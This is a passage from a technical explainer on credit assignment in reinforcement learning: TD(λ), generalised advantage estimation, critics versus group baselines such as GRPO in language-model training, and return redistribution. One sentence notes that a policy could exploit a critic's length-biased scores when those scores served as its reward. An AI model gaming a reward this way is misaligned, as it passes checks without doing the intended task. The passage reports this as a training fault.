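In the first episode, the first four TD errors are zero because each is the difference between two predictions of 0. The error at the last step raises the prediction for state 5 to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from state 4 to state 5 also produces a positive error, which raises the prediction for state 4 to 0.25. Value moves back by one state per episode and reaches state 1 in the fifth.

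An eligibility trace lets the final TD error update earlier states as well. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, a state visited k steps ago receives 0.9ᵏ of the update.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step updates, after 1 episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One-step updates, after 3 episodes | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| One-step updates, after 5 episodes | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
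| Traces with λ = 0.9, after 1 episode | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Traces with λ = 0.9, after 5 episodes | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The difference between one-step updates and λ = 0.9 grows with the length of the chain. In a chain of 100 states, one-step updates leave the first state's value at exactly 0 for 99 episodes, and it takes 199 episodes to reach half its true value. With λ = 0.9, it reaches half in about 20 episodes. All of these episodes end in the reward, so an agent that seldom succeeds would need many more. Sutton also pointed out that an agent with a stored episode can update the last state first and work backwards, which carries some value to the first state in a single pass.

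An actor that learns from the same TD errors also improves from the last action backward. In Barto's account of one-step updates, when a reward comes only after a correct sequence of actions, the first success strengthens only the last action. In later successes, the TD error also becomes positive one step earlier and strengthens the preceding action. The error at the reward shrinks as the critic learns to predict the reward. Barto notes that the activity of dopamine neurons shifts in a similar way.

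### TD(λ) as an average and as a trace

The method in the lower rows of the table is TD(λ), and there are two ways to define it. The first uses returns of different lengths. An n-step return adds up n observed rewards and then uses the critic's prediction for the rest:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

TD(λ) averages the returns of every length, with weights that fall by a factor of λ for each extra step:

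Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ) [ Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + … ]

With λ = 0.9, the one-step return gets 10 per cent of the weight, the two-step return gets 9 per cent, and the weights continue to shrink by a factor of 0.9 until the end of the episode. The full return gets all the remaining weight. *An Empirical Evaluation of True Online TD(λ)* (2015) calls this the forward view and uses it to explain why TD(λ) learns faster than one-step updates.

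The second definition uses traces. At every step, the agent multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then updates every state in proportion to its trace:

eₜ(s) = γλeₜ₋₁(s) + 1 if s = sₜ, and γλeₜ₋₁(s) otherwise

V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜeₜ(s)

If the critic's predictions stay fixed during an episode, the two definitions give the same result. The difference between the averaged return and the current prediction is then a sum of TD errors:

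Gₜ^λ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

A visit at step t leaves a trace of 1 at that step, γλ at the next and (γλ)² at the one after, so the trace adds up the same series. The total changes therefore match when the agent saves its updates for the end of the episode. If it applies each update immediately, later TD errors depend on predictions that have already changed, and the match is usually only approximate, though closer at small learning rates. In the five-state chain, the match is exact either way because each state has its own entry and the agent visits each state only once.

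The trace version can learn during the episode without storing the episode. For a neural network, the trace has one entry per parameter, and each step adds the gradient of V(sₜ) to the trace instead of 1. Sutton proved that TD learning makes exactly the same weight changes as supervised learning from the final outcome when λ = 1, the predictor is linear and the weights change only between episodes.

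Sutton also tested intermediate values of λ on a random walk over five states with an exit at each end. The learner had to predict, from each state, the chance of leaving on the right. He used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went over each set until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. With a single pass through each set, the best value was about 0.3, partly because one-step updates carry value back slowly. These results apply to a tiny problem with a separate entry for each state, where bootstrapping works especially well.

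### Generalised advantage estimation

A policy gradient needs an estimate of each action's advantage. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) applied the same averaging to this estimate. The resulting method, GAE, became a standard part of actor-critic training.

If the critic is exact, the average TD error after an action equals the action's advantage, because rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) is then an unbiased estimate of Q(sₜ,aₜ). The TD error alone is therefore one possible estimate. Adding more TD errors gives estimates that rely on more observed rewards:

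Âₜ⁽¹⁾ = δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ⁽²⁾ = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

In the second line, γV(sₜ₊₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every intermediate prediction in the longer sums cancels in the same way.

GAE averages these estimates with weights (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. The term γˡδₜ₊ₗ appears in every estimate with k greater than l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. This gives

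Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

which is the averaged return of TD(λ) minus the current prediction. The policy-gradient estimate multiplies it by the score zₜ and sums over steps. Reordering that sum gives an equivalent version with traces:

Σₜ zₜÂₜ = Σₜ δₜeₜ, where eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + zₜ

The trace now accumulates the scores of past actions, and each TD error reinforces those actions according to how recent they are. The GAE formula had appeared in earlier work, including a 1998 paper by Kimura and Kobayashi, as Schulman and colleagues acknowledge. They contributed a more general analysis and demonstrated the method with large neural networks.

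They also describe the TD error as a reshaped reward. Suppose picking up a key leads to a reward 200 steps later. An exact critic's prediction rises when the agent picks up the key, so the whole effect of that action appears in its own TD error. Later TD errors still vary, but their average doesn't depend on whether the agent picked up the key, so a low λ removes noise without losing any credit. With a poor critic, part of the effect appears only in later TD errors, and a low λ removes that part too.

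### What λ trades

Without discounting, a TD error reaches an action k steps earlier with weight λᵏ:

| λ | 10 steps earlier | 100 steps earlier | 1,000 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | effectively 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the critic has learned anything useful, the only informative TD error may be the one at the final reward. With λ = 0.95, an action 100 steps earlier receives 0.6 per cent of that error. In the 100-flip example, if the critic predicts 1/2 everywhere, λ = 0.95 reduces the variance about tenfold but shrinks the expected gradient for the decisive first flip 160-fold. The agent therefore learns little about early actions until the critic learns which early states lead to success.

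A low λ also makes the policy gradient depend on the critic's errors. Suppose two actions lead to states with true values of 0.6 and 0.5, but the critic predicts 0.4 for the better state. With λ = 0 and no intermediate reward, the update favours the worse action, and collecting more trajectories doesn't help until the critic improves. GAE gives the prediction for the next state a weight of γ(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.95 and no discounting, the error of 0.2 shifts the estimate by only 0.01, and the update favours the better action. But if the critic also underrates the next 60 states by 0.2, the total shift is about 0.19, and the update again favours the worse action.

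With λ = 1, all the predictions after the first cancel:

Âₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … − V(sₜ)

The critic now serves only as a baseline, so its errors can add noise but cannot bias the gradient. For example, if it predicts 0.9 for a state worth 0.5, it lowers the estimated advantage of every action there by 0.4. Only the observed return carries credit back, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. Because the learned baseline doesn't carry credit back, Sutton and Barto's textbook, quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, doesn't count REINFORCE with such a baseline as an actor-critic method.

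Schulman and colleagues update the policy before fitting the critic to the same batch, so that the baseline stays independent of the actions it is used to evaluate. If they fitted the critic first and it matched the batch perfectly, every TD error could become zero and the policy would learn nothing.

In these experiments, intermediate values of λ usually worked best. For cart-pole balancing, the best ranges were 0.92 to 0.99 for λ and 0.96 to 0.99 for γ. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, they were 0.96 to 0.99 for λ and 0.99 to 0.995 for γ. The robot learned a stable gait from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. When it had to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 performed about equally well. Setting λ = 0 caused too much bias.

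These ranges may not carry over to tasks with one reward at the end. The robots received a reward at every step, mostly for forward speed or head height, and each step lasted a hundredth of a second. With λ = 0.96, credit extends back about 25 steps, or a quarter of a second. This may be enough to connect a leg movement to a change in speed, but an agent whose first decision determines a result hundreds of steps later would need a much better critic or a λ closer to 1.

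### What discounting cuts off

Both γ and λ reduce the weight of distant events, but they introduce different errors. Setting λ below 1 biases the gradient only when the critic is wrong, whereas setting γ below 1 changes what the critic predicts, so even a perfect critic gives a biased gradient if the goal is to maximise the undiscounted total. Schulman and colleagues treat γ as a tool for reducing variance, and estimate that it mostly removes effects more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

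Discounting can therefore change which action the agent prefers. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 300 steps is worth 0.49 now, so an agent would choose an immediate reward of 1 instead. With γ = 0.999, the later reward is worth 7.4, and the agent would wait. Taking the immediate reward is the right choice under the objective with γ = 0.99, so better credit assignment can't correct it.

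Discounting also makes the critic easier to learn. Pignatelli and colleagues note that the Bellman operator, which replaces every prediction with the expected reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, is a γ-contraction. Each application therefore multiplies the largest prediction error by at most γ. The upper bound on this error halves after 69 applications with γ = 0.99, but only after 693 with γ = 0.999.

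### An early measurement of the cost of a longer horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how the cost of training grew with the horizon. They trained small image networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward of 1 for each correct answer. Each digit was independent of the last. To create an artificial horizon of h steps, they set λ = 1 and

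γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

With h = 1, γ is zero and each answer receives credit only for its own reward. With h = 199, γ is 0.99, and each answer also receives credit for many later rewards that it did not affect. Hilton and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the covariance of the gradient estimate:

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

The matrix Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and Π is the noise from crediting actions with unrelated rewards. Neither depends on h, so for long horizons the variance grows roughly linearly with h, as does the number of interactions needed to compensate.

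They tested horizons from 1 to 256 and counted the interactions needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy. The count rose almost linearly with the horizon, though the fit was worse for short horizons and larger models. At long horizons, doubling the horizon roughly doubled the compute needed to train a model of a given size. Changing the horizon had little clear effect on the exponent that relates the best model size to the compute budget. Forecasts at the time used this relationship to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require.

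The experiment isolates the effect of noise, since its rewards were not delayed and the agent did not need to explore. The linear growth matches the coin flips, but not tasks where every step has to succeed and rewards become exponentially rare. Hilton and colleagues speculated that a real task's horizon depends on how long rewards lag behind the actions the agent is currently learning. This lag may grow during training as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback, and γ sets only an upper limit on it.

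## Are learned value functions worth their cost when training language models?

The critic used to train a language model is usually a second language model as large as the first, whereas the critic for a simulated robot is a small network that adds little compute to training. From 2024, many developers of language models dropped the critic and used the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. The evidence supports that choice for single responses that take little compute to sample. The case for a critic is stronger for long agent tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute, though there is little direct evidence.

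### PPO's second network

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, long served as the default algorithm for training language models with rewards. It makes several updates from each batch of responses, so the policy gradually moves away from the one that produced the data. PPO measures this movement with a ratio, ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ), and maximises the average of

min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

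where ε is often 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action is 20 per cent more probable than it was, and the token then contributes no gradient. The same happens in the other direction for a negative advantage. The advantages come from GAE, which needs a prediction from the critic at every token.

The critic is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that gives one number instead of next-token probabilities. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating a response, running the policy on it again to record its probabilities and training the policy on it take about 10 operations per parameter for each token. The critic adds about 8, so PPO uses about 1.8 times the computation of the same training without a critic.

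Memory can be the tighter limit, because the critic has its own weights, gradients and optimiser state. In *T1*, the policy and the critic each had 122 billion parameters. They ran alternately on the same processors, and each had to fit into 95 GiB per device.

### Baselines from a group of responses

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, samples G responses to one prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

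Âᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ

Here rᵢ is the reward for the whole response i. The baseline leaves that response out, so it does not depend on the actions in response i, and the gradient stays unbiased.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

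The division changes how much the model learns from each prompt, though some summaries of GRPO omit it. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight responses, each with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

| Correct responses | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
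| 7 of 8 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's advantages are 1.75 times as large as RLOO's when half the responses are correct and 2.65 times as large when only one is. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, and does not follow the exact gradient of the average reward.

Neither formula contains the step t, so every token in a response receives the same advantage. If we ignore clipping, the original GRPO update for response i is

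(Âᵢ / Tᵢ) Σₜ zₜ

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens and zₜ is the score of each one. The division by Tᵢ makes the push on each token depend on length. In a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens, each token receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 1,000. Among correct answers, the tokens of shorter ones gain more, a preference that Lian (2025) notes in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*.

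A group produces no update when all its responses get the same reward. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, found that the share of responses in such groups rose from about 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent during a GRPO run. One remedy, dynamic sampling, keeps generating responses until a prompt has at least one success and one failure. If the model succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average, which is about 10 for p = 0.1 and 100 for p = 0.01. Lian got the best results without dynamic sampling, but found that larger groups made training steadier and more accurate.

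The group average is a better baseline than these problems suggest. With eight responses per prompt, the variance of the advantage is only a seventh higher with the RLOO baseline than with the prompt's exact success rate. All eight responses also contribute to the gradient, so none is generated only to compute a baseline. The larger weakness is that the average estimates the model's chance of success at the start of the response and is not updated as the model writes.

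### How good were the critics?

In principle, a critic can track how the probability of success changes during a response. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested whether critics do this in practice. They stopped responses partway, had the model finish each one several times and averaged the rewards. This average is an unbiased estimate of the value at the stopping point, so it can be used to check a critic or replace it. The learned critics were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps, and PPO with these averages in place of a critic outperformed ordinary PPO on mathematics problems.

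Shan and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,024 problems. They generated several candidate next segments for each problem, estimated each segment's true value from 32 continuations, and counted how often the critic's top choice was the best one. The last column is for a critic, discussed below, that reasons in words before it gives a number.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
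|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic's value estimates were somewhat informative, but its comparisons between neighbouring steps were often wrong. A policy gradient that relies on the critic to assign credit depends on these comparisons.

There are competing explanations for the weakness. Shan and colleagues attribute it partly to the limits of a single forward pass. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers before it answers, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, there are value functions that no such network of practical size can compute. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict a fixed policy's success rate, ten times at each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the results varied sharply with the random seed. The experiment is stronger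 evidence than the theory, which concerns specially constructed tasks and may not apply to ordinary mathematics problems.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) instead attributes critic instability to how critics are optimised. Its method freezes and calibrates a critic from an ordinary PPO run, then uses the critic's predictions as both the baseline and the only reward. The critic's scores depended on length, which the policy could exploit when those scores served as the reward. Correcting the scores and reducing them to pass or fail prevented this.

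### Pretraining the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) had already identified faults of the second kind, including one in how the critic is initialised. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers often start the critic from a reward model, which scores finished answers and does not predict how often the current policy will succeed. The policy is already competent from pretraining, so the critic starts far behind it.

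The other fault was that, with λ = 0.95, the final reward decays almost to nothing before it reaches the early part of a response thousands of tokens long. The paper's method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on responses from the frozen policy before reinforcement learning begins. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so the final reward reaches every token undiminished, and keeps a separate λ for the policy.

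VAPO, also from 2025, kept these repairs and made the policy's λ depend on the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so credit travels back over roughly 5 per cent of the response in both cases. The final reward still has almost no direct effect on the first token's credit, which must come through the critic's predictions. VAPO scored 60.4 per cent on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model, over 10 points more than DAPO, a leading critic-free method at the time. VAPO also changed several other parts of the algorithm, so the critic accounts for only some of that gain. In 2026 the score is useful mainly as evidence that PPO's collapse on long reasoning was avoidable.

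*T1* measured how much critic pretraining helps, using explained variance:

1 − Var[G − V] / Var[G]

A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that predicts the same number everywhere scores 0. Without pretraining, the critic started at −33.6, which means its errors varied almost 35 times as much as the returns did. Subtracting its predictions made the advantages much noisier than using no baseline. Its score was below zero for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. For a later run, the developers first trained a critic together with a policy for one pass over about 15,000 tasks, and kept only the critic. That critic's score never fell below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. The runs also differed in tasks and rewards, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

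A critic with high explained variance may still be unable to identify the decisive action. The reward in the second run depended on the number of tests passed, and some tasks had far more tests than others. A critic could therefore explain much of the variance just by recognising which tasks offered more reward. In smaller trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate for the critic raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward did not improve.

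### Improving on GRPO without a critic

Xu and Ding replace both the critic and the group with a running record of how often the model solves each prompt. The record consists of two numbers, α for successes and β for failures. After each new response with reward r, which is 0 or 1, they become

α ← fα + r and β ← fβ + (1 − r)

and the next baseline for that prompt is α/(α + β). The factor f is below 1 and falls further when the policy has changed a lot since it last saw the prompt, so old results count for less. The method uses one response at a time, and it more often selects prompts that the model solves about half the time.

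With Qwen3-8B and a Python tool, the method scored 63.8 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, against 60.4 per cent for GRPO, when the model took a majority vote over 32 answers. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0 per cent against 55.7 for GRPO. The speed advantage may be greater for agents, because a group has to wait for its slowest trajectory. In a simulation with a few very slow trajectories, collecting 24 samples took 112 seconds without groups and 486 with them. But the faster scheme kept the first 24 of 48 trajectories to finish, which biases training towards tasks that end quickly.

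This record still gives every token in a response the same advantage. Parthasarathi and colleagues try to fix that with eligibility traces. They take the trace form of GAE and substitute the group advantage for every TD error. Without discounting, the total weight on token j of T is then

Â (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵀ⁻ʲ)

With λ = 0.99, this is close to 100Â for most of a long response and falls to Â at the last token. The weights depend only on position, so a good step and a bad step at the same position get the same weight. Real TD errors would differ from step to step, and with an accurate critic they would be largest where the chances of success changed.

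The method nevertheless beat GRPO in all four models tested, by an average of 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points over five mathematics benchmarks. Better credit assignment may not explain the gain, because a variant that reduced the weight of the first tokens instead of the last performed about as well. The method also limited negative advantages to −0.1, which may have helped. Training became less stable.

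Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, tested the traces without that limit. They measured pass@16, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The better of two λ settings scored about 0.5 points below GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 5.3 points above it on a 4-billion-parameter model.

Their own method, S-trace, passes credit from later tokens back to only the fifth of earlier tokens where the model was most uncertain. A token can receive this credit even when clipping has removed its own gradient. S-trace beat GRPO by 1.8 points on the smaller model and 6.2 on the larger. Choosing the fifth at random produced about 2.6 of those 6.2 points, so selecting tokens by uncertainty seems to help but does not explain the whole gain. On an 8-billion-parameter model, S-trace scored 11 points below GRPO on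 AIME 2024 and almost 15 above it on AIME 2025.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why GRPO works as well as it does. It argues that backpropagation through the transformer's attention layers already carries information about value, because later tokens depend on the internal states at earlier ones. The approximation omits the effect of each sampled token on what follows. The bound on the resulting error grows with the model's uncertainty, so the guarantee is weakest at the uncertain choices where credit matters most. GRPO also multiplies the signal passing back through attention by the same advantage for every token.

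### A critic that reasons

To address the limits of a single forward pass, Shan and colleagues built GenAC, in which the critic reasons in text before it estimates a value. GenAC divides a response into segments of about 120 tokens. At each boundary, a language model reads the partial solution, reasons for about 300 tokens and rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a strong model may be able to finish a partial solution that a weak one could not.

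The critic itself learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 − (r − v)² for predicting v when the outcome is r. The expected reward is highest when v equals the true probability of success. After training, the critic's mean squared error was 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5, which was given the same prompt but not trained for this purpose.

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, GenAC reached an average of 51.9 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 50.0 over three runs and VC-PPO 50.9. GenAC had only one run, which was 0.7 points above the best VC-PPO run. The estimated computation for the whole of training, including any pretraining of the critic, was much less even:

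| Method | Source of the baseline | Computation relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group average | 1.0 |
| PPO | Critic without pretraining | 1.8 |
| VC-PPO | Pretrained critic | 2.1 |
| GenAC | Reasoning critic | 4.5 |
| VinePPO | Four sampled continuations per segment | 7.8 |

GRPO was trained without the extra computation in the accuracy comparison, so more training or larger groups might have closed the two-point gap. Shan and colleagues calculate that using fewer segments, or training the critic on only some of its predictions, would considerably reduce the computation GenAC needs, but they did not test how these changes affect accuracy.

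### The T1 terminal agent

The strongest argument for a critic in 2026 comes from long agent tasks. *T1* used PPO to train a model that types commands into a Linux terminal. The model has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for any token. It trained on 15,000 tasks, with 512 trajectories per update and only one attempt at each task. The reward, given at the last token, was the number of automated tests passed divided by 20.

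| Benchmark | Original model | After supervised training | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks solved | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, tasks solved | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, average reward | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

The 64.0 per cent is the highest score among the checkpoints, which the developers tested every ten steps on the same benchmark, so it probably overstates performance somewhat. From step 20 to step 60, the scores were between 55 and 57 per cent.

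The developers set both γ and λ to 1. With these settings, the critic serves only as a baseline and passes no credit back to early actions, although they describe it as distributing credit over the trajectory. GenAC also used λ = 1, so two of the best recent results with critics don't depend on bootstrapping.

Before choosing PPO, the developers tried GRPO with the same tasks, reward and number of processors. GRPO's reward did not trend upward, and it solved 51.7 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.1 at both steps 10 and 20. PPO had reached 56.2 per cent by step 10, which is four more tasks out of 89. The GRPO evaluation stopped at step 20, but PPO's largest gains came after step 60, so the comparison does not show how far GRPO would have fallen behind in a full run.

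Trajectories also grew longer. During the main run, the average rose from 10.4 turns to about 21 and then levelled off. In earlier runs with the 27-billion-parameter model, turn counts kept growing, passing 50 in a run with a length penalty. A reward for each additional test gives an agent reason to continue. In one campaign, the agent also repeated finished work because the software almost always failed to summarise the agent's history, and the average rose from 22 turns to 30.

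In one evaluation, the final agent used 94 turns per task, three times as many as before PPO. On the hardest group of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, its success rate rose only from 30 to 33 per cent.

### When a critic pays

Sequence length matters because the chance of success can change greatly during a long trajectory. A group average does not adjust for that change, as Jiang and colleagues' search experiments showed. For a single mathematics response of a few thousand tokens, a pretrained critic gained about one point over GRPO but used twice the computation, so an ordinary critic is hard to justify at this length. A critic can remove more noise in a long agent task, provided that it can recognise progress partway through.

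The cost of a rollout can matter more than its length. If running the language models is the only expense, PPO breaks even with GRPO when the critic reduces the number of trajectories needed by 44 per cent. If running the environment costs as much as GRPO's model computation, the required reduction falls to 29 per cent. It falls further as sandboxes, tools and waiting make up more of the total cost. Group methods also become less attractive when completion times vary more, because one slow trajectory can hold up the whole group. This mattered for the terminal agent, where each training step took about an hour.

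Whether a critic can be replaced by something that needs less compute depends on how often training reuses prompts. Xu and Ding's record needs no second network, but it took eight responses per prompt to initialise and improves only when the same prompts return, so it suits a fixed set of problems that the model practises many times. The terminal agent attempted each task once in each of three passes, which is too few attempts to estimate a success rate for each task. A critic can apply what it learned on other tasks to a new one, and averaging the results of several attempts at the new task also gives a baseline. The group average is simpler if attempts are quick, but if each one occupies a sandbox for an hour, a pretrained critic with λ at or near 1 is probably the better choice.

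## Can credit be sent directly to the action that earned it?

When λ is 1, a critic reduces noise, but the observed return still goes to every earlier action. Some methods try to assign credit more selectively. Return redistribution moves reward to the steps where a forecast of the return changed. Hindsight credit assignment compares how probable an action was before and after the outcome became known, and counterfactual credit assignment subtracts the effect of luck that became visible only later. All three work well in small environments when their predictions are accurate. But those predictions are hard to learn on long tasks, and none has yet shown a large, general advantage at scale.

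### Return redistribution

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to read a trajectory step by step and predict its total reward after each step. Let gₜ be the prediction after step t, with g₀ = 0. RUDDER replaces the environment's rewards with the changes in this prediction:

r̂ₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

After the last step, a payment of R(τ) − g_T corrects any remaining error, where R(τ) is the total reward the agent actually earned.

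Suppose an agent picks up a key in half of its episodes, and with the key it opens a door 70 per cent of the time, for a reward of 1. An accurate network predicts a reward of 0.35 at the start, which the agent receives regardless of what it does. Picking up the key raises the prediction to 0.7, so the agent immediately receives 0.35 for that action. Opening the door earns the remaining 0.3. If the agent has the key but never reaches the door, the prediction falls to 0 and the agent loses 0.7. These rewards add up to 1 when the door opens and 0 when it doesn't, as the original rewards do.

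Because the totals match, the optimal policy stays the same. A policy's expected return is Σ_τ P(τ) R(τ). Redistribution doesn't change P(τ), because the environment responds to actions as before, and it doesn't change R(τ), because the redistributed rewards add up to it. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, even if the network predicts badly. The argument requires γ = 1, because discounting would make a reward count for more when it moves earlier.

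With exact predictions, an action's own credit is also enough to judge it. The credit for later steps averages zero, because the prediction after the action already includes everything the agent can expect to follow. In the 100-flip example, the first flip receives 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and the other 99 receive nothing.

An exact critic's TD error has the same property, so RUDDER's main advantage is how it learns the predictions. It trains an LSTM on complete episodes with supervised learning, without bootstrapping, so value doesn't have to move back one state at a time.

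The guarantee about the optimal policy does not cover an agent that learns only from the reward assigned to each individual action. If the network's prediction rises at the door but not at the key, picking up the key gets no reward. An agent that sums the assigned rewards from each action onward will still learn to pick up the key, but the intermediate predictions cancel in that sum. This leaves R(τ) − gₜ₋₁, the same quantity that REINFORCE with a learned baseline uses. Relying only on nearby rewards therefore involves the same trade-off as a low λ in GAE.

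A network can also predict well and still miss the decisive action. If the final state shows that the agent is holding the key, the network can predict the reward from that state alone. To reduce this problem, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that the pickup appears in the input at the step where it happens. Mesnard and colleagues object that RUDDER still uses time as a proxy for credit. It credits any change in the prediction to the step where the change occurs, even if luck caused it.

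One of RUDDER's main tests used a grid on which the agent makes 20 moves. Going up and then right loses 50 points at step 2 but earns 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 points at step 2 and nothing later, and the moves after step 2 have random effects. The correct opening therefore looks worse at first, although its total is 100 instead of 50. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned it significantly faster than both TD methods with eligibility traces and several forms of potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the optimal policy. Its lead grew as the delay increased. RUDDER was also faster on two other small tasks with delayed rewards. The RUDDER paper warns that the LSTM takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce misleading rewards.

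*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes three later methods that simplified the prediction problem. The first learns a reward for each state and action so that the rewards in a trajectory add up to its return. The second spreads the return uniformly over all steps, as in Minsky's equal-shares scheme. The third fits the return using a random subset of the steps, as a compromise between the first two.

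### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work out how relevant each earlier action was to it. Let h(a|s,s′) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it reached state s′ a certain number of steps later. We can write the probability of taking a and then reaching s′ in two ways:

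π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s) h(a|s,s′)

Dividing both sides by π(a|s) P(s′|s) gives

h(a|s,s′) / π(a|s) = P(s′|s,a) / P(s′|s)

The ratio is above 1 if the action made the later state more likely, below 1 if it made it less likely, and exactly 1 if it had no effect. Harutyunyan and colleagues use it to weight each later reward:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ Σ_{k≥1} γᵏ (h(a|s,sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a|s)) rₜ₊ₖ ]

Here r(s,a) is the average immediate reward. The expectation covers all trajectories from s, including those where the agent took a different action. A single trajectory can therefore update the values of all the actions available in s, which helps when the policy rarely tries the better action.

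In the 100-flip example, the final state might show only how the first flip landed. The hindsight probability that this flip was heads is then 1 after a rewarded trajectory, compared with 1/2 beforehand, so the ratio is 2 for heads and 0 for tails. For every other flip, the ratio is 1 for both sides, so their updates cancel exactly. The variance of the gradient estimate is 0.06, compared with 6.2 for a constant baseline. The variance is also 0.06 if the last flip decides the reward and the final state shows that flip, whereas no state-dependent baseline could improve on 6.2 in that case.

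In practice, a classifier learns h by predicting the action from the two states, and the formula divides its errors by π(a|s). Suppose an irrelevant action has a probability of 0.01, so the true h is also 0.01. If the classifier estimates 0.03, the action appears to triple the later rewards. The effect on the policy gradient is smaller, because the gradient of a rare action's probability is small.

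A second version of the method conditions on the return G instead of a later state, and it is less stable. It turns the ratio upside down:

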